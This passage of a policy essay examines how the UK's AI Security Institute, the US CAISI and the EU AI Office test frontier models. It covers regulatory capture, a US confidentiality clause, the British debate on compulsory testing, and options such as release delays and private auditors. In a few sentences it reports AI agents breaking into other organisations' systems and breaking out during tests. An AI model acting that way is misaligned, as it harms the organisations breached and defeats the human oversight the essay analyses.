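Careers are another route. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected to Anthropic's appointment of Matt Clifford to a global lobbying role. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI. In a letter published by the House of Commons, Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information. Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, Lord Booth-Smith,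 was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak founded AISI.

There is no public evidence that either man's move affected AISI's findings. The greater worry is officials still in post who hope to work for a developer later. A ban on taking such jobs for a year or two after leaving government would help, but it would also put off some of the specialists an institute most needs, who often plan to stay only a short time.

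People can also come to share an industry's outlook without wanting anything from it. The legal scholar James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. Kwak thought that American financial regulators had adopted bankers' views before the 2008 crisis partly because they moved in the same circles as bankers and admired their expertise.

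AISI's staff often come from frontier developers, and may find the same questions interesting as their former colleagues do. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that a laboratory test of a general model reveals very little about a product built on it, because safety depends on who uses the product and where. It wanted AISI to work with sector regulators on such products. An institute full of model specialists could easily neglect this work without meaning to favour anyone. But many people who leave developers for AISI are more worried about AI than the average official, so a shared background doesn't necessarily make them lenient.

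Carpenter and Moss's fairly strict test for capture requires evidence that the industry itself meant to divert a public body from the public interest and acted on that intent. The largest known changes at AISI and CAISI don't meet this test. A British minister removed bias from AISI's agenda, and White House officials stopped most of CAISI's reports. Rachovitsa adds that NIST told scientists working with CAISI to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. So far, politicians have changed these institutes more visibly than companies have, although companies may have lobbied the politicians.

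### The American clause that bars regulators from using what developers share

The U.S. House of Representatives' June 2026 draft, which would establish CAISI by law, contains a confidentiality clause that would limit how far voluntary access could help regulators. The clause covers any information a developer gives the centre's director for the centre's work. It would exempt this information from freedom-of-information requests and forbid anyone to make it public without the developer's consent. It would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using it "to regulate an activity" of the developer related to that information.

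The argument for the clause is that it would make developers more candid. Cooperating takes staff time and causes delay, and it also carries the risk that a regulator will use what the company reveals against it. The clause would nearly eliminate that risk inside the United States, so an engineer who knew of a weakness could tell the testers without first asking a lawyer what a regulator might do.

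The law firm Ropes & Gray advised companies to examine the confidentiality and intellectual property terms carefully before joining the voluntary reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026. Aviation also offers some support for the clause. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration does not use them to punish the pilots unless the reports concern a crime or an accident. Without that protection, pilots would probably report much less.

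But the American clause goes further than the aviation rule. Suppose a developer gives CAISI its own test results, which show that an unreleased model can help someone make a dangerous virus, and then releases the model anyway. Because the developer had shared the results, CAISI could not publish them without the developer's consent, and no American regulator could use them to restrict the model.

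A regulator could still gather the same evidence independently. The draft leaves existing reporting duties unchanged, so if California law required the developer to report the danger, the state could act on that report. The developer might argue that the state knew where to look only because of what CAISI had learned, and a court would have to decide whether this counted as using the information.

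The first of two larger doubts about the wording is whether the findings of CAISI's own tests count as information that the developer provided. If they do, the director's freedom to publish evaluations means little for unreleased models. Otherwise, regulators could use the findings, and the clause would protect developers less than it seems to.

The clause may also prevent officials from using information from one developer to write general rules. A rule for all frontier developers would regulate the one that supplied the information, so on a broad reading the clause would forbid that use. That would defeat much of the purpose of building regulatory capacity through voluntary tests. Congress could still pass a new law, because an earlier statute doesn't bind it, but agencies and states would have to follow the clause.

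Congress passed a narrower ban in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Governments cannot use the warnings that companies share under the Act to regulate those companies' lawful activities, but they can use them to inform rules on the security of information systems. A similar exception here, together with one for serious and immediate danger, would preserve most of developers' candour. Although secrecy for trade secrets and attack methods is easy to justify, a ban on all regulatory use is hard to justify because it would deny the information to officials who could act on it when a developer would not.

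### The British debate on compulsory testing

The Ada Lovelace Institute called for statutory powers in May 2024, after three of the four main developers had reportedly failed to give AISI early access. It wanted AISI and other regulators to be able to compel access to models, training data and documentation, and to block the release of products that seemed too unsafe. It compared the voluntary system to testing a new drug by the manufacturer's own standards, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It noted that effective safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, so the industry might have to pay fees.

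It also argued that evaluations are "meaningless" without the power to block a dangerous model. This was too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since repaired faults that institutes found. The argument is much more convincing when a developer wants to release a model despite a bad result. By July 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute was suggesting the power to block releases more tentatively, alongside certification for private evaluators, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*.

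The Labour government initially seemed to agree that a law was necessary. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says the government promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It would also put AISI on a statutory footing, but to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. The campaign group ControlAI wanted AISI to become an independent regulator that licensed frontier developers.

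The government did not introduce a bill. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, and that the minister promised none in reply. That December, according to its *AI Safety Debate* (2025), another MP regretted that there would be no AI bill in the current session and asked for a stronger statutory remit for AISI.

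Narayan defended the voluntary system on 3 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. He told Sandle, a Reuters journalist, that AISI had early access to almost every Western frontier model and that only the United States had anything similar. He said he cared about protecting the public rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism", and would look at regulation if it became a better way to protect them.

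This was a reasonable defence at the time, since a law could hardly have given AISI many more models than it was already getting, but it barely addressed whether the access would last. Less than a month later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

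The government's first step towards compulsory rules dealt with AI incidents rather than testing. On 12 October, Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Many details were still missing, including which organisations would have to report.

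Byrne's committee questioned four developers the next day. Anthropic's Booth-Smith told MPs that voluntary commitments were not enough and that rules should be compulsory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI agreed that some rules should be, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's representative would not back a compulsory framework and preferred to talk about standards, while Meta's representative praised Britain's existing regulators, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

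In these answers, two of AISI's closest partners asked for binding rules, so wanting to avoid a law doesn't fully explain why companies grant access. The two partners may, however, expect rules that burden their competitors more than themselves. Google DeepMind, which had given AISI early access before either of them, did not ask for binding rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic also said that they would act if AISI or the intelligence services showed that a model was dangerous. OpenAI could pause the model's training or release, and Anthropic would withdraw it if the evidence was convincing, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Both added that they don't always control models that run on other companies' computers. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the same hearing that AISI doesn't certify, approve or reject models. Nobody had settled what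 AISI would have to find before the companies acted, or who would decide whether the evidence was convincing.

In November the committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks, pause risky training and delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide how much risk to accept, AISI would supply evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

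Prime Minister Burnham has so far preferred an international agreement. On 30 November he proposed four guardrails, one of which would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes him asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation, but it announces no British law on testing. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his plan with the view of President Trump, who had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

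The MP Alex Sobel has also introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines by a system's ability to defeat or get round human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Bills without government support rarely pass, and this one would prohibit a kind of system rather than set up routine testing of current models.

### What legal powers gave the European Union

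Unlike Britain, the European Union regulates general-purpose AI models by law. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2026. A company that refuses to give the office information or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In 2026 this did not bring the EU early access to the leading models. By May, AISI had already published its tests of Mythos, while the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting the model. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but officials had not yet decided which EU body would receive it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission hinted that it could demand such models once its new powers began in August, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление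 на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic proposed access for the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, in late May. The two sides argued for months about its scope, and American export controls in June complicated the talks. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but would not get Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and there is no public sign that the AI Office tested a leading model before release that year.

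The EU's experience does not show that legal powers put developers off. The AI Office could not use its powers until August, so for most of this period the EU was negotiating much as Britain did, but with less testing experience and without AISI's long relationship with the companies. Anthropic had also signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the act, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. ENISA got access about five weeks after the powers took effect. The powers may have helped, but talks were already under way.

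The AI Office's powers proved more useful for getting information. After the summer's break-ins, it found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests covering security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. This account comes from a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). AISI could only have asked again if it had found the same documents inadequate.

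*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. This is probably partly because the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents broke out during tests. A law that attaches duties to products on sale also gives a regulator only a weak claim to early access to a model that its developer is still building or sells only in another country.

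### Options for adding compulsion

A government could keep voluntary testing and add one or more of the following.

| Option | Likely effect on cooperation | Hold over a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing | Guarantees a minimum, but may reduce help beyond it | Strong if the developer wants to sell in the country |
| Power to demand information | Small, if limited to serious matters | Similar, but harder to enforce without a local office |
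| Power to delay release | Large loss of candour if the testers hold the power | Can delay the launch only in that country |
| Private auditors | May draw developers' time and attention away from the institute | Depends on the contract or on the law of the developer's home state |

A law on compulsory testing would first have to define what testers can access. eWeek points out that the law could cover only the underlying model, or an agent with tools, passwords and internet access, which may be much more dangerous. Parliament would also have to decide who judges whether a model is powerful enough to need testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put this question to developers before the October hearing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). If the companies decide this themselves, a compulsory system could leave out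 the same models as a voluntary one.

The law could set a minimum number of days for testing and require developers to provide a version with reduced safeguards, but it could not easily make an engineer explain a half-finished filter to AISI every day, as Anthropic's staff did at critical times. Some companies might do only what the law required. However, developers would still benefit from skilled testers, so there is no strong reason to think this closer cooperation would stop.

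The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested making access a condition of doing business in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people. This condition would probably work for most American models, since their developers want British customers. It would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. If the US government forbade early access and the UK government required it, a developer would most likely postpone its British launch. A Chinese company that lets anyone download its model may have no British business to lose.

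A power to demand information would be easier to introduce. It needs fewer technical staff, and OpenAI has already accepted the principle for incidents. Britain also has some experience of supervising these companies. ITPro reports that the country's data protection regulator told Reuters it has regular supervisory contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, so a foreign head office doesn't put a developer entirely beyond British law. But documents are a poor substitute for testing, because a company can report only the dangers it has found.

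The power to delay a release is the only one of the four that deals directly with a developer that disputes a bad result. It is also the most likely to make developers cautious about what they tell the testers. The committee's plan to give this power to a separate regulator would help, but only if AISI and the regulator agreed on what they could share. If the regulator automatically saw everything AISI learned, developers would treat AISI as part of the regulator. A reasonable compromise would let AISI alert the regulator to a serious danger, but require the regulator to confirm the danger with its own tests before stopping a release.

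American companies are turning to private auditors. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

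Audits could cover routine matters that an institute has no time for, such as whether a company follows its own safety policy. The Illinois law requires them, while the accord relies on companies to keep their commitments. Neither gives a foreign government the right to see the results. However, a developer could agree to share them, and a country such as Britain could make an approved audit a condition of sale.

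A private auditor may be more exposed to capture than AISI is. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, a critical report can cost the auditor its income. A government could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself and funding them through a levy on developers. An institute could also repeat a random sample of the audits, if the law gave it access to the same models.
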